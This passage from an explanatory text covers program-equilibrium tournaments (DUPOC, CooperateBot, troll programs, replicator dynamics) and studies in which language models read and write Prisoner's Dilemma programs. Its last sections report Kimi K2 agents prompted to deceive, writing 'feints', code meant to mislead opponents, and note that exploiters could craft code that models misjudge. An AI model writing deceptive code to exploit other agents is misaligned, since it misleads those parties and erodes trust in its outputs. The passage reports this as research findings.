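Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but a few DUPOCs can spread even in a population of DefectBots, just as two CliqueBots would finish ahead of the DefectBots in Howard's tournament. DUPOCs spread slowly at first because their advantage is tiny while they are rare.

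CooperateBot survives because DUPOC has removed the programs that would exploit it. Full cooperation at the end of a run therefore doesn't mean that every surviving program is safe. A population of only CooperateBots is vulnerable to DefectBot, DBot and EBot, and a population of only TitForTatBots is vulnerable to OBot. No program in the library can earn more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC does.

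Mixed populations also have some protection against DefectBots. Suppose 80% of the programs are CooperateBots, 20% are DUPOCs, and a few DefectBots arrive. The DefectBots earn about 2.4 and spread. CooperateBots lose one unit to each DefectBot they meet, while DUPOCs lose nothing, so the CooperateBots decline relative to the DUPOCs. Once there are fewer than two CooperateBots for each DUPOC, the DefectBots earn less than the DUPOCs and decline relative to them. If chance had already eliminated every DUPOC, nothing would stop the DefectBots.

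The simulations don't show how often this would happen, because replicator dynamics include neither chance nor the arrival of new programs. In this model, each program's share of the population stays fixed once all the surviving programs earn the same. A real population could drift towards CooperateBot. Readers raised this concern about FairBots when Barasz and colleagues announced their results.

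### Changing the library

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries.

| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CUPOD | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten, with two "trolls" added | 97.5% |
| Twelve, with CIMCIC and DIMDID also added | 100% |

Each troll cooperates with every program except one, which it recognizes by its exact text. DupocTrollBot defects only against DUPOC. It cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it while DUPOC earns 0. This gives DefectBot an early advantage, and 23 of the 1,000 populations were still at full defection when the longest simulations ended. By then, DUPOC was so rare that it hardly ever met another copy of itself.

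The twelve-program library adds CIMCIC, which makes the same moves as DUPOC against all eight original programs but has a different text. DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise it as DUPOC, so it cooperates with CIMCIC. Every population then reached full cooperation again, and CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC. So a population can be safer with several differently written programs that cooperate with each other, which differently written CliqueBots could never do.

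The results also depend on whether proofs of failed searches fit within the limit, which is an open question. If they do, DUPOC and DBot cooperate with each other, and so do DUPOC and EBot. DUPOC then gets 2 from each of them instead of 3, and they each get 2 from DUPOC instead of −1. The fully cooperative equilibria stay the same, but two additional partially cooperative ones appear. Of 1,000 populations, 959 reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection at the end.

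None of the four libraries includes CliqueBot or PrudentBot, although Duclaux and colleagues separately list PrudentBot's moves against the other programs. If proofs of failed searches don't fit, PrudentBot defects against everyone and couldn't invade any of the fully cooperative equilibria. The libraries also have no programs that randomise, so the results don't show how the ε-grounded FairBot would do.

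If they do fit, the listed moves imply that PrudentBot would disrupt some of these equilibria. It gets 3 from CooperateBot, 2 from DUPOC and 0 from TitForTatBot, so it averages more than 2 whenever CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots. In a population of two thirds CooperateBots and one third DUPOCs, it would average 2.67. CooperateBot therefore survives in the simulations partly because they include no program designed to exploit it.

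Duclaux and colleagues justify the small library by pointing out that adding a program that always does worse than some other program wouldn't change the equilibria. But when proofs of failure fit within the search limit, PrudentBot isn't such a program.

### Can language models read these programs?

So far, people have designed the competing programs, but a language model can also write them, and it could judge an opponent's code without searching for a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate with CooperateBot in all ten rounds. The strategies came from the Axelrod library, a public collection of such programs.

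The researchers also removed comments and class names so that models couldn't rely on names like "TitForTat". In a harder version, they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the twelve models. "With reasoning" means the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
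|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, with reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, without reasoning | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small effect of scrambling suggests that the better models followed the code's logic rather than just recognising familiar names. They made more mistakes on strategies that use randomness. All twelve models came out between July 2024 and July 2025, so newer ones may do better.

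These scores don't show that a model could safely decide when to cooperate. Nobody wrote the 239 strategies to mislead a reader, but someone writing an exploiter can search for a program that the model misjudges. The question is also too narrow, because it covers only the opponent's behaviour towards CooperateBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot but exploits TitForTatBot, which relies on this test to decide whether to cooperate.

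### Can they write good responses?

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini (released in April 2025) to write programs in response to an opponent's code. The two players take turns, and on each turn the model reads the opponent's current program, writes a response, and revises it using error messages and scores from test games.

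In three simple coordination games, the programs found the best outcome almost immediately. One of these games pays each player 11 if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Results were much less stable in a task where two players move around a grid and must collect food together. Some programs came close to the best known result, but later revisions often made the average worse.

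The players in these experiments had no conflict of interest, so neither could gain by exploiting the other or disguising its intentions. Also, the model reads the opponent's code before writing a program, but the finished program doesn't read it. This setup is closer to the sequential game in which CopyBot was enough for cooperation than to a game in which two programs read each other at the same time.

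### What happens when models compete

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested conflicting interests with Kimi K2, a model Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Two agents wrote Python programs that received each other's source code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent then saw the opponent's code and the results, and wrote a new program. Each run had ten "meta-rounds", including the one played with the first programs, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing.

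Each agent's prompt gave it one of three aims: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where it helped. The researchers also ran the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents. The other two types exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The main measure is average payoff, which doesn't translate directly into how often the programs cooperated.

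The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, classify the agents' tactics using each program, its author's plan and the opponent's previous version. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they often used feints, meaning code that seemed mainly designed to mislead. Because these agents had been told to deceive, the feints show that the model could write misleading code, but not that it would do so without being told to. The classifications also depend on GPT-4o's judgement and on written plans that no opponent saw.

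The programs read their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, but increasingly by rewriting their code between games. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often ended up as versions of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complicated until the last meta-round.

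Tit for tat works without reading any code because the base game has ten rounds, but it is exploitable. An opponent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth scores 32, while tit for tat scores 27. Each would have scored 30 if both had cooperated throughout. A program that read the opponent's code could predict this defection. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reciprocity over several rounds than about cooperation in a single play.

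Finally, the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs of the three types of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria, but the dynamics compare only three prompts given to one model. A different prompt or a handwritten program might earn more than any of these three.
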